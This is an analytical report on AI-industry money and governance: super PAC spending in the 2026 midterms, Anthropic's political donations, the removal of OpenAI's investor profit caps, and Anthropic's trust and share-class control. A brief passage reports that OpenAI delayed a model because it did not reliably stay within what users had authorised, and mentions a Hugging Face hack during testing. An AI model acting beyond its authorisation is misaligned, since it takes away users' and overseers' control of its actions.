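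Leading the Future copied Fairshake, a crypto political network that supports friendly candidates and opposes hostile ones in both parties. The Intercept (2026) reports that Andreessen Horowitz also funds Fairshake, as do two crypto companies it has invested in.

Andreessen and his co-founder Ben Horowitz each gave Leading the Future $12.5 million in August 2025 and another $12.5 million in February 2026, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*. Brockman and his wife, Anna, together gave $25 million. The four gave more than 90% of the $80.8 million that the network's committees disclosed.

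The network itself claimed more than $140 million by April 2026, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Some of the difference may be pledges that never arrived, and some may have gone to an affiliated nonprofit, Build American AI, which does not have to name its donors. The spending is also hard to trace. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) relays a finding that the network routed more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations, a practice that a watchdog says breaks disclosure rules.

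### Anthropic's $40 million

On 12 February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit that two former members of Congress had set up to oppose Leading the Future. Anthropic (2026) said the group would push for transparency from frontier labs, export controls on AI chips and rules on biological weapons and cyberattacks. It would also oppose any federal override of state laws unless Congress passed stronger safeguards.

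The press reported Anthropic's $20 million gift to Public First as election money. Birnbaum's *Anthropic pledges $20 million to candidates who favor AI safety* described it as a boost in the fight against Leading the Future. But Anthropic had barred Public First from using the gift to influence federal elections, and neither corrected the reports for two months. Transformer's *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections* says Anthropic disclosed the restriction only after a reporter asked whether the gift complied with a ban on political contributions by government contractors. Transformer thought the confusion probably helped Public First by making it seem to have more money for federal elections than it did.

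Anthropic gave another $20 million in July and this time stated the restriction openly. The gift may still have helped candidates indirectly. A nonprofit of this type normally has to keep election work below half of its spending, so each dollar it spends on education lets it spend nearly a dollar of other donors' money on elections. If it spent $40 million on education, it could spend almost $40 million on elections.

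Citation Needed's *Public First* lists about $3.15 million in direct donations to the group from Anthropic employees, including $1 million from Dario Amodei and $400,000 from Jan Leike. The sources of most of the remaining money are not publicly known. The group's Republican committee had raised $8.41 million by the end of September, according to Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC*, and about 94% of that came from Public First Action, which does not disclose its donors.

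### What the election spending achieved

Leading the Future spent at least $54 million on the 2026 midterms, and Public First spent more than $63 million by its own count, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Citation Needed gives a figure of $37.3 million for Leading the Future because it counts only the committees' reported spending for or against named candidates. Leading the Future supported 48 candidates, of whom 41 won, and Public First supported 17, of whom 10 won.

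These win rates are weak evidence of influence, because Leading the Future mostly chose safe seats. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that only 5% of the two networks' direct spending up to late October went to contested general elections.

The biggest fight was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, who co-wrote the RAISE Act, New York's law on frontier AI, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, which might discourage other state legislators from writing such laws. But Stan (2026) points out in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

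The victory also led to setbacks for the network. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reports that Public First Action raised $20 million in ten days that month, which its organisers attributed to a backlash against the other side's spending. OpenAI's staff protested, and Brockman dropped a planned second gift of $25 million. In October the investor Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic funder, said he would not give again.

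The candidate Leading the Future spent the most on in a competitive general election also lost. It and a linked committee spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, which Trump had carried by 18 points. Public First helped elect the author of Colorado's AI law and Wiener, whose bill Andreessen Horowitz had fought in 2024.

Even some of the winning candidates Leading the Future backed may disappoint its donors. The group spent over $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, Florida's next governor, who then supported state AI regulation. It still has an easier task than Public First, because it mainly needs to block legislation. Its spokesman noted that an AI law needs 60 votes in the Senate, so access to a few dozen lawmakers could be enough to stop one.

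### Where Anthropic's own investors stood

Some of Anthropic's backers agreed with its policy. Jaan Tallinn's Future of Life Institute supported SB 1047, and Dustin Moskovitz's Open Philanthropy had funded a research group whose political arm co-sponsored the bill. Reid Hoffman, whose venture firm Greylock had invested in Anthropic, publicly defended the company in October 2025 as one of the good ones, according to MEXC's *CEO Anthropic membantah 'klaim tidak akurat' dari czar AI Trump David Sacks*.

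Anthropic's largest shareholders disagreed with it on regulation. Google opposed SB 1047, and press reports in June 2025 said that lobbyists for Amazon and Google were urging the Senate to pass the ten-year ban on state AI laws. Amodei argued against the ban in the New York Times that month. Nvidia, which also bought shares in Anthropic, has a more direct conflict with it, because Anthropic campaigns for tighter limits on exports of AI chips, Nvidia's main product. Anthropic called for those limits again in both of its 2026 announcements, so Nvidia's investment evidently did not stop it from campaigning.

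Venture investors seem to have complained about Amodei's tone more than about any bill. 凤凰网's *Anthropic创始人的"抽象"B面* (2026), a translation of a report by The Information, describes a closed meeting where a director proposed a publicity campaign about AI's benefits, such as new drugs. Amodei refused because he thought the stakes were closer to human survival. Other investors complained that he ignored even experienced technology executives when the company was in serious trouble. During the Pentagon dispute, some investors told Reuters that he had antagonised officials he should have courted (*Anthropic investors push to de-escalate Pentagon clash over AI safeguards, sources say*).

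There is no public record of a venture firm asking Anthropic to drop its support for a particular law. Firms may have asked privately, or they may not have asked because they thought state transparency laws would barely affect the value of their shares.

### Does Anthropic use fear to win favourable rules?

David Sacks, a venture capitalist and then Trump's adviser on AI and crypto, made the best-known version of this charge. In October 2025, after Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark published an essay about his fear of AI, Sacks accused the company of frightening people to capture its regulators. He also blamed it for state laws that he said were damaging startups. By September 2026, other Trump allies were working to make Amodei the face of AI "doomerism", as Curi and Caputo reported in *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* (2026).

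Andreessen had laid out the theory two years before Sacks, in a 2023 essay that compared AI regulation to Prohibition, when Baptists wanted to ban alcohol for moral reasons and bootleggers profited from the ban. He likened people who were sincerely worried about AI to the Baptists and AI executives who wanted protection from competitors to the bootleggers, and he thought the bootleggers usually win.

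On this argument, it doesn't matter whether Amodei is sincere. Anthropic already tests its models and writes long safety reports, so a law requiring both would cost it little. Its warnings help pass the law and advertise its product. The rules it wants on chip exports, and on rivals who train models on Claude's answers, would hold back the Chinese labs that make some of its cheapest competitors. Anthropic also dropped its own promise to pause in February 2026, the same month it paid for a campaign for rules that would bind the whole industry.

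Amodei replied to Sacks that harming startups would make no sense because tens of thousands of them are Anthropic's customers. This answers only part of the charge, because startups that train competing models are not among those customers. Rules that burden these competitors could also leave startups that build on Claude with fewer alternatives. Anthropic made a better point in its February announcement, where it said transparency rules should cover only the developers of the most powerful models.

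The main bills allow a rough test.

| Measure | Who would have paid | In favour | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California, 2024 | Developers of models costing over $100m to train | Anthropic, with reservations; Elon Musk | OpenAI, Google, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz | Governor vetoed it |
| Ten-year ban on state AI laws, Congress, 2025 | Labs already paying for safety work that rivals could skip | Google, Meta, Amazon, Microsoft | Anthropic | Senate removed it |
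| SB 53, California, 2025 | Mainly developers with over $500m revenue | Anthropic | Industry groups; OpenAI wanted compliance with federal or EU rules to count instead | Became law |
| RAISE Act, New York, 2025 | Mainly developers with over $500m revenue | Anthropic and OpenAI, once the governor had signed it | Industry groups | Became law |

SB 1047 offers weak support for the charge that AI labs back regulation to burden their rivals. Anthropic first asked Wiener to weaken the bill by dropping a new state regulator and limiting the state's power to sue before any harm had happened. After he accepted many of its changes, Amodei wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. A company that wanted to burden its rivals had little reason to ask for a softer bill, though a critic could say that Anthropic was reducing the requirements to match what it already did. Musk's support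 also counts against the charge, because his own lab would have had to make more changes to comply.

The two laws that passed can't have given Anthropic much of an advantage. They mostly require large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and OpenAI and Google already published such plans. A company with over $500 million in revenue can afford the paperwork, and smaller companies are exempt from most of it.

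The charge is more serious against Anthropic's later proposals. In its July announcement, Anthropic said that "transparency alone is insufficient" and that governments should be able to slow or block models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe. Nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it, so a regulator with that power would probably be strictest with open models, which compete with Claude on price. Some competitors also object that such rules would help China catch up, according to Hindustan Times' *Why Anthropic doubled its AI policy funding to $40 million*.

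But the government could use the same power to stop Anthropic's own best product. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Gives $40 Million to AI Regulation Group* (2026) notes that the government had already briefly shut down two of the company's models over security concerns. A company that only wanted protection from competitors would probably ask for something less dangerous to itself. Anthropic may have broken its promise to pause because it thinks pausing alone would hand the lead to a rival and wants a law to stop everyone at once, or because it no longer wants to pause. Only its conduct under such a law would show which explanation is right.

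### Reading motives from donations

It is unclear whether Andreessen and Horowitz could expect to profit from their $50 million, because most of a venture firm's gains go to its clients. Suppose the firm's AI holdings were worth $10 billion and the two men personally kept 5% of any further gain. Their spending would have to raise the value of the holdings by $1 billion, or 10%, for them to get their $50 million back. They might have expected that large an effect if they feared strict laws in several large states, but the simpler explanation, that they believe what they say, is also possible.

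They also gave to many other causes, so AI policy was one interest among several. *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, by Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, puts the donors' total for the election at $116 million, mainly to Republicans.

The gifts from Anthropic's staff are just as ambiguous, because many employees own shares in the company, which might benefit from the rules. Leike left OpenAI over safety before he donated to Public First, and his departure is better evidence of his beliefs than the donation. A gift is generally the strongest evidence of a donor's beliefs when the donor stands to lose money if it succeeds, as Tallinn does.

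None of Anthropic's venture investors appears among the donors that Citation Needed lists for Public First. That doesn't rule out their support, because any of them could have given to Public First's parent nonprofit without the public finding out.

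## OpenAI's limits on investor returns, and their removal

In 2019, OpenAI tried to weaken the profit motive by contractually capping what each investor could earn. It removed the cap in October 2025, after investors had made billions of dollars in funding conditional on a new structure.

### The mission before the money

OpenAI's leaders decided in early 2019 that they needed billions of dollars for computing and staff. OpenAI was a nonprofit and couldn't sell shares, so they created OpenAI LP, a company that could take investment and pay out profits. The nonprofit's board controlled the company. OpenAI (2019) called it a "capped-profit" company. Investors and employees could earn up to an agreed limit, and any returns above that limit belonged to the nonprofit.

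OpenAI's investors all signed an agreement that the company's duty to OpenAI's charter came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". In the charter, a statement of principles, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that came close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. OpenAI printed the warning to investors in big purple boxes at the start of their paperwork. In a later version, it advised them to think of their investment in the spirit of a donation.

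Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a stake in the company at one time. Only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, including any decision to pay investors. Investors therefore couldn't count on a payout, even one below the cap. But OpenAI wrote that it might update the structure as the world changed.

### How the cap works

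An investor receives either its share of the company's payouts or the cap times the sum invested, whichever is smaller. If s is the investor's share, D the total the company distributes, c the cap and I the investment, then:

payment = min(s × D, c × I)

OpenAI capped returns for first-round investors at 100 times their investment. TechCrunch gave the example of a $10 million investment, which could return at most $1 billion. The table assumes that the $10 million bought a 1% share of all payouts.

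| Total payouts | Investor's 1% without a cap | Investor's payment with the cap | Excess for the nonprofit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5bn | $50m | $50m | none |
| $50bn | $500m | $500m | none |
| $100bn | $1bn | $1bn | none |
| $1tn | $10bn | $1bn | $9bn |

The cap has no effect until OpenAI has paid out $100 billion, which would already make it one of the most profitable investments in history. The investor gains a cent from every extra dollar up to that point, then gains nothing further and has no financial reason to push for more.

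A cap can also change how much risk an investor wants the lab to take. Suppose OpenAI could take a gamble with an even chance of tripling all its payouts or wiping them out. An investor who expects $100 million would favour the gamble, because the average result is $150 million. An investor who expects to reach the $1 billion cap would oppose it, because tripling the payouts would bring nothing more and the average result is only $500 million. The break-even point is $500 million, so only investors who expect more than fifty times their money back would oppose this gamble.

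Returns at Anthropic, which never had a cap, show how rarely a limit of 100 times the investment would matter. At the listing, Jaan Tallinn's shares were worth about 260 times what he had paid. A cap would have limited him to about $6 billion and sent the other $9.6 billion to a nonprofit. FTX's shares, if it had kept them, would have been worth about 87 times their cost, so the cap would not have applied.

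The cap also did little to make investors patient, because an investor sure of reaching it would still want to get there sooner. It applied only to payouts from OpenAI, so it didn't limit what a cloud company earned by selling OpenAI computing power, or what an investor gained from close ties to OpenAI and access to its technology. Fortune (2024) suggested that some of the technology companies then considering an investment mainly wanted those ties and that access.

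### Lower caps for later investors

The 100x cap applied only to the first round, whose investors included Khosla Ventures and Reid Hoffman's charitable foundation. OpenAI negotiated later caps with each investor and expected these caps to fall as its success became more likely. In 2021 Altman said the cap was "single digits now", according to the forum post *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*.

Fortune (2019) reported that Microsoft was not part of the first round, and the companies did not announce the cap on its returns. Press reports in 2023 said Microsoft could earn at most about $92 billion on $13 billion invested, or roughly seven times its money, which fits Altman's remark.

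A low cap can start to matter early. Ignoring dilution, an investor's shares reach the cap when the company's value has grown by the same multiple. Microsoft made its largest investment in January 2023, at a valuation of about $29 billion. Seven times that is about $200 billion, which OpenAI passed in its March 2025 funding round. This comparison is rough because Microsoft had a right to a share of profits rather than ordinary stock. Still, it suggests that the limit was close to affecting OpenAI's largest backer, although OpenAI had presented it as relevant only to enormous success.

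OpenAI may already have agreed to loosen the limits. According to press reports from 2023, the caps were to rise by 20% a year from 2025, though OpenAI did not publicly acknowledge the change. At that rate, a cap of 100 in 2025 would pass 200 by 2029 and 600 by 2035. An investment still below its cap would never reach it if it grew by less than 20% a year. OpenAI could still have said that it capped profits, but most investors would never have reached the limit.

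### Funding with a deadline

OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in its October 2024 funding round. Reuters had reported the month before that the planned valuation depended on removing the profit cap. According to press reports at the time, investors could ask for their money back if OpenAI did not change its structure within two years.

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a public benefit corporation that would run the whole business. The nonprofit would become a minority shareholder and pay for charitable work in health care, education and science. Its stake was reportedly worth about $30 billion, or between 9% and 19% of the company, depending on the valuation.

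SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor, set a stricter deadline when it led the round of March 2025, announcing that the total investment could fall from $40 billion to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. Sherwood News reported that missing the deadline could also have wrecked OpenAI's strained partnership with Microsoft. A few days before the restructuring closed, SoftBank reportedly approved its remaining $22.5 billion on condition that OpenAI complete it, according to SiliconANGLE's *Newly completed OpenAI restructuring gives Microsoft $135B stake* (2025).

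The attorneys general of Delaware and California, Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta, supervise OpenAI's nonprofit and objected to its loss of control. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) credits their pressure for OpenAI's announcement in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in charge. The officials saved part of the nonprofit's authority, but the new plan still removed the caps on returns, as investors had wanted.

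### What the nonprofit exchanged

OpenAI completed the recapitalization on 28 October 2025, replacing its owners' existing claims on the company with new ones. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation. The foundation received a 26% stake in the business, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%, according to OpenAI. The returns on their shares are not capped.

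Before the deal, the nonprofit reportedly owned about 2% of the company, plus all the profit above the caps. So it gave up most of the profit above the caps in return for a large share of the profit below them. The table compares the two arrangements, assuming for illustration that the old caps added up to $500 billion. It ignores later dilution and the foundation's right to extra shares.

| Total payouts over OpenAI's life | Nonprofit under the old rules | Foundation with 26% |
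|---|---|---|
| $300bn | $6bn | $78bn |
| $662bn | $172bn | $172bn |
| $2tn | $1.51tn | $520bn |
| $10tn | $9.51tn | $2.6tn |

The foundation does better than it would have under its old claim if total payouts stay below about 1.3 times the combined caps, and worse above that. Nobody outside OpenAI can calculate the break-even point in dollars because the company has never disclosed all the caps. If the caps really were to rise by 20% a year, the old claim was losing value each year that payouts were delayed.

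In 2019, OpenAI said that if it succeeded, it would create orders of magnitude more value than it owed to investors and staff. If its leaders still believed that in 2025, they gave up what they expected to be the most valuable part of the nonprofit's claim. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that a fair exchange would have left the nonprofit with more than half the company, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*.

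OpenAI responded that the foundation also has a warrant, a right to receive more shares later. It pays out only if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years, and it pays more the further the price rises above that. OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares the warrant covers. PitchBook (2026) complained that investors therefore can't estimate how much the warrant would dilute them, and the public can't judge whether it makes up for the lost profits.

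Critics also dislike the warrant's deadline. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), by a group of campaigners that includes a former OpenAI employee, argues that the foundation could gain from speed when the public needs caution. Under the old rules, the nonprofit already stood to profit from enormous success, but there was no deadline for achieving it.

New investment has since diluted the foundation's stake. The $122 billion round that OpenAI (2026) announced in March would have cut a 26% stake to about 22%. The smaller stake would still be worth roughly $275 billion at November's valuation of $1.25 trillion.

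### What Delaware and California required

The foundation controls the company through special voting shares, called Class N, regardless of what percentage of the company it owns. These shares give it the sole right to appoint the company's directors. It can also remove them, and the company needs its approval to change the mission, sell itself or create other shares with a vote on directors.

These powers appear in the agreement that the California Department of Justice (2025) signed with OpenAI the day before the deal closed. Jennings obtained similar terms for Delaware, where the attorney general legally represents the people a charity exists to serve, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity.

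On safety and security, OpenAI's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. This is stricter than the balancing duty of Anthropic's directors, but it doesn't cover the rest of OpenAI's business. Not For Private Gain criticized the rule for not explicitly covering lobbying, where a lab's commercial interests and its mission can also conflict.

The foundation's Safety and Security Committee has the most direct power. It reviews how OpenAI develops and releases models and can demand further safeguards or stop a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The company had to sign a contract giving the committee an effective right of approval over safety and security actions. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, sits on the foundation's board but not the company's. He can attend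 every company board meeting and receives the same information as its directors.

Not For Private Gain described the committee's approval right as the most important improvement on the 2024 plan. It also pointed out that the full scope of the committee's powers depends on an unpublished document from September 2024, and that part-time directors can't supervise thousands of employees without staff of their own.

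The attorneys general also secured regular meetings with OpenAI's leaders and a yearly public report on the mission. OpenAI must give California 21 days' notice before the foundation agrees to a change of control or gives up its right to appoint directors. The state cannot veto either step, but the notice gives it time to go to court. The foundation's board can also give up its Class N shares.

Shareholders can still push back by removing directors, which takes a two-thirds vote and is limited to a third of the board in any 12 months. When the deal closed, shareholders other than the foundation held 74% of the shares. If each share carries one vote, they would have needed about nine-tenths of those shares to remove a director against the foundation's wishes. The foundation would then choose the replacement, so this power is weak, but directors who want to keep their seats may still take it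 into account.

California also had a financial interest in the outcome. In its agreement with the state, OpenAI first promises to keep its headquarters there. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that AI-related venture capital in California reached $366 billion in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. There is no evidence that this made Bonta settle for less, but investors' money gave the state a reason not to drive away a company it supervised.

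### The committee's first year

There is no public record of the Safety and Security Committee stopping a release in 2026, though OpenAI had plenty of occasions to consider it. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra had become its first model to reach its "Critical" level for cyberattack capability, which required stronger safeguards. It began releasing the model that week.

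Later that month OpenAI held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model did not reliably stay within what users had authorised it to do, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. She presented the delay as the company's decision and did not mention the committee. OpenAI wrote only that the committee may oversee its safety decisions in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November. The public can't tell whether the committee pressed for the delay in private, or whether managers acted because they expected it to object.

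The hack of Hugging Face in July happened during testing, so a power to stop releases could not have prevented it. The committee's duty to review safety during development covers testing, but OpenAI has not said publicly what the committee knew about the test environment beforehand.

Under another of the attorneys general's terms, the foundation had a year to add a second director who did not also sit on the company's board. On 9 September, about six weeks before the deadline, it appointed Paul Christiano, the AI safety researcher who had advised Open Philanthropy while working at OpenAI. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the agreement's first year, notes that nine of the foundation's eleven directors still sit on both boards. It also suggests that OpenAI may have timed the appointment for good publicity after the hack. That may be so, but Christiano is also far better qualified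 to question a safety decision than most corporate directors.

The attorneys general soon became more active than the committee appears to have been. California subpoenaed OpenAI around the end of September, and Delaware also served a subpoena (Baker, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*, 2026). Bonta then sued on 16 November. He accused OpenAI of knowingly developing dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and he wants a judge to order changes and make the company give up any profits from the practices he objects to (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

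OpenAI replied that the suit seemed to single it out for a problem every major lab has found, and that it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. Press accounts of the suit describe claims of public nuisance and of unfair or fraudulent business practices, but do not mention a breach of the 2025 agreement. Bonta had kept his right to sue on other grounds, and he may have found general state law easier to use than the agreement's partly secret terms.

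### Did investors buy out a safeguard?

The critics are largely right about the money. Investors made funding depend on the restructuring, and OpenAI went through with it and removed the caps. It is less clear whether the caps protected anyone. No investor is publicly known to have stopped pressing OpenAI for growth because it had reached its cap. The caps would have mattered most if OpenAI had come close to building AGI and its owners had stood to make trillions, but OpenAI removed them before anyone could see whether they worked.

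OpenAI argued that it could not raise enough money without removing the limits on investor returns. Altman wrote that the company needed hundreds of billions of dollars and might eventually need trillions, according to TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters*. The $122 billion round five months after the deal that removed the limits fits his argument but doesn't prove it. Investors were also putting large sums into Anthropic at the time, so some of them might have accepted a generous cap. For example, someone who invested in OpenAI in March 2026 with returns capped at ten times their investment would not have reached the cap until the company was worth more than $8 trillion.

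A stock market listing was probably a bigger obstacle. *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI filed confidentially for one in June 2026. Listed shares have to be interchangeable, but under the old rules two investors could own the same percentage of OpenAI and have very different limits on their returns. OpenAI could have replaced these limits with the same cap on every share. That would have made the shares less attractive to anyone hoping for an enormous gain but kept some of the original idea. There is no public sign that OpenAI seriously considered it.

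OpenAI also replied that the nonprofit remained in control. Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that this control "is illusory", because he saw no evidence of the nonprofit ever imposing its values on the business. He overstated this, because the nonprofit's board had dismissed Altman in 2023, if only for a few days. But OpenAI deserves little credit for keeping the nonprofit in charge, because its 2024 plan would have ended that control. The nonprofit kept control because two state officials, neither of whom had invested in the company, had the legal power to object.

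## Who controls Anthropic, and what shareholders paid for little say

Anthropic limited its investors' votes but never capped what they could earn. Investors paid $81 billion for its shares when it listed in November 2026, but seven of its founders can outvote all other shareholders combined, and a trust with no financial stake picks most of the board.

### A trust to choose the directors

Anthropic's founders made it a public benefit corporation in 2021, but that didn't settle who its directors would be. In 2023 they created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, five people without shares in the company who would eventually have the power to elect and remove a majority of the board.

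Dario Amodei told Time in 2024 that markets handle many things well but not harms that fall on outsiders, such as those from AI models that act on their own or threaten national security. Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, gave a more practical reason: a lab earns more by releasing its best model early, but its safety researchers become surer of a model the longer they test it. He said the founders did not want to be forced to launch before they were ready.

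Anthropic's executives picked the first five trustees for their knowledge of AI safety, national security and social enterprise. The trustees included Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND, Kanika Bahl, head of the development nonprofit Evidence Action, and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a forum post based on the company's charter.

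The trust also receives advance notice of actions that could significantly alter the company. Its trustees can advise and choose directors, but according to the S-1, they have no authority over strategy or daily management (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*).

### Three years to a majority

The trust gained its power over the board in steps as Anthropic raised money. In May 2024 it could fill one of the board's five seats, and it chose Jay Kreps, head of the data company Confluent. Time reported that the trust would be able to fill a second seat that July and a third in November, because Anthropic had already passed the fundraising milestones in its charter.

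Trust-appointed directors did not become a majority until 14 April 2026, when the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis. This was about 17 months later than Israel had said. The business ethics professor Kingston, who had followed the trust on a forum, mentions an outer deadline of September 2027, which the trust met early. But in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, trust-appointed directors were still a minority.

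The trust soon lost its majority, at least in practice. By early October 2026 the board had grown to seven seats, and Kreps was no longer a director. Four of the seats belonged to the trust, but one of those was empty, so its appointees were three of the six sitting directors. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive broke ties, so Amodei would have decided the matter if the trust's three directors had opposed the other three.

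Anthropic wrote in its S-1 that the trust's directors will be a majority of the "authorized members" of the board, a number that includes empty seats. The trust can restore its majority by filling the vacancy, but until it does, it has less power than most descriptions of the company suggest.

### Who could overrule the trustees

For years, outsiders couldn't tell who had the power to get rid of the trust. The charter let shareholders convert the trust's special stock into ordinary shares only if both the trust and a supermajority of several share classes agreed. loops concluded that any way to override the trust must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

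A supermajority of Anthropic's investors could terminate the trust, according to an academic paper comparing Anthropic with OpenAI that Fortune (2026) described in June. The paper still favored Anthropic's design, but said the company had not resolved the conflict between profit and mission.

Under such a clause, an activist investor could buy or recruit enough votes to end the trust, install managers who cared only about profit, and sell once the shares rose. Amazon's and Google's large stakes would have made this easier if they had counted towards the threshold.

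One proposed remedy was to give each shareholder votes equal to the square root of the number of shares it held. An investor with a million shares would then have 1,000 votes. A hundred employees with 10,000 shares each would also hold a million shares, but they would have 100 votes each, or 10,000 in total. However, the investor could also get 10,000 votes by splitting its shares equally among 100 subsidiaries.

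Anthropic finally made the trust agreement public in October 2026 as an exhibit to its S-1, alongside the founders' agreement, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). After reading the S-1 closely, thezvi concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If that is right, the power to override it has moved largely from investors to insiders.

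### The five classes of share

Anthropic's new charter divides its common stock into five classes. Only Class A was for sale.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public, founders, other investors | One per share, at most 49.9% in total on general matters | Yes | No expiry |
| N | Mainly strategic partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Same as Class A | Generally becomes Class A when sold to an unaffiliated buyer |
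| T | The trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of directors | None | No expiry |
| F | A company owned by seven founders (one share) | 50.1% on general matters | None | After fewer than three founders remain |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | None | With Class F |

Class F, the biggest change, gives Anthropic's leaders extra votes for the first time, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*, which reported the plan before the filing became public. The single share belongs to Founder LLC, whose members are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Benjamin Mann, often called a co-founder, is not a member, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*.

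A founder can lose membership by quitting, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for cause. Class F begins to expire after 90 days with fewer than three founders remaining, a process that takes about three years. The September draft of the prospectus also counted founders' successors, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. If the final terms do the same, the Class F share could outlast all seven founders.

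Class E is more unusual. According to thezvi, employees' votes depend almost entirely on how many of their shares they have pledged to charity. Rijo reports that employees lose this stock if they go to work for a competitor.

Anthropic has also set up a Public Benefit Fund and given it 846.8 million Class N shares, roughly a twentieth of the company, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The shares were worth about $70 billion at the listing price. They carry no votes, so management can't use the fund to increase its own voting power.

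### Working out the votes

On general matters, such as shareholder proposals and the election of directors whom the trust doesn't choose, an investor's share of the vote is:

0.499 × (the investor's Class A shares ÷ all Class A shares)

Someone with 10% of Class A therefore has 4.99% of the vote. Someone who bought every Class A share would have 49.9%, and the founders could still outvote them with their single share. Selling more Class A stock doesn't change this, because the founders' 50.1% is fixed.

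The listing sold an estimated 13% of Class A shares and only about 6.5% of the general vote. At $83 a share, $81 billion buys about 976 million shares, and the founders' reported holdings imply that there are roughly 7.4 billion Class A shares in total.

The founders also vote their own Class A shares. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that these shares give each founder 1.6% of the total vote, or about 11% together, which brings their combined vote above 61%. They own roughly a tenth of the company and have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. If they do, they will own about 2% of the company and still cast 50.1% of the general vote. Lichtenberg calculates that a founder could give away as much as 98% and keep a say in Class F.

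Each founder has one vote inside Founder LLC, so four of them can direct the 50.1%. If only three founders remained, two could direct it, and those two could be brother and sister.

If the founders can't reach a majority, for instance because six of them split three to three, Class F's votes are divided in the same proportion as Class A's. If Class A holders vote 60% to 40% for a proposal, it passes by that margin. Ordinary shareholders therefore decide a vote only when the founders are deadlocked, and even then the founders' own shares are a large part of that vote.

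### Who fills each board seat

The trust's power to elect directors is separate from the 50.1%, and the two can't be added together.

| Seats | Before the listing | After the listing |
|---|---|---|
| Two | Common shareholders elected Dario and Daniela Amodei | Classes F and A elect them |
| One | Voting preferred shareholders, mostly outside investors, elected Yasmin Razavi | Classes F and A elect this director, whom the September draft did not name |
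| Four | The trust elected Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan, with one seat vacant | The trust elects all four |

Outside investors therefore lost the only seat they had filled themselves. Under earlier charters, certain decisions on an unpublished list needed approval from either 61% of the directors or the investors' director. The charter had dropped that rule by October 2026, and loops found that the investors' director had only one special power left in it. If that director opposed certain issues of new stock, such as a new employee share plan, investors received protection against dilution.

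NDTV Profit notes that the trust can't dismiss Amodei as chief executive. But it could elect directors willing to dismiss him, and four would be enough on a board of seven. He could then remain a director, because his seat belongs to the founders and the Class A holders.

When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, Anthropic's investors and customers asked Israel whether the same could happen at Anthropic. He told them it couldn't. This reassured them, but a body meant to guard safety might one day need to remove a chief executive quickly.

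The trust also has an odd side effect. Because it elects most directors, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules and does not have to fill its nominating committee with independent directors. The company used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president, on the committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. A trust set up to be independent of management thus gave a senior manager a place on the committee that normally considers candidates for the board. (The audit and compensation committees are fully independent, Financial Express reports.)

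Once Class F ends, the board will divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms. Companies adopted this arrangement to resist hostile takeovers, because a buyer can replace only about a third of the directors each year. The trust will still elect the majority, so public shareholders won't gain control.

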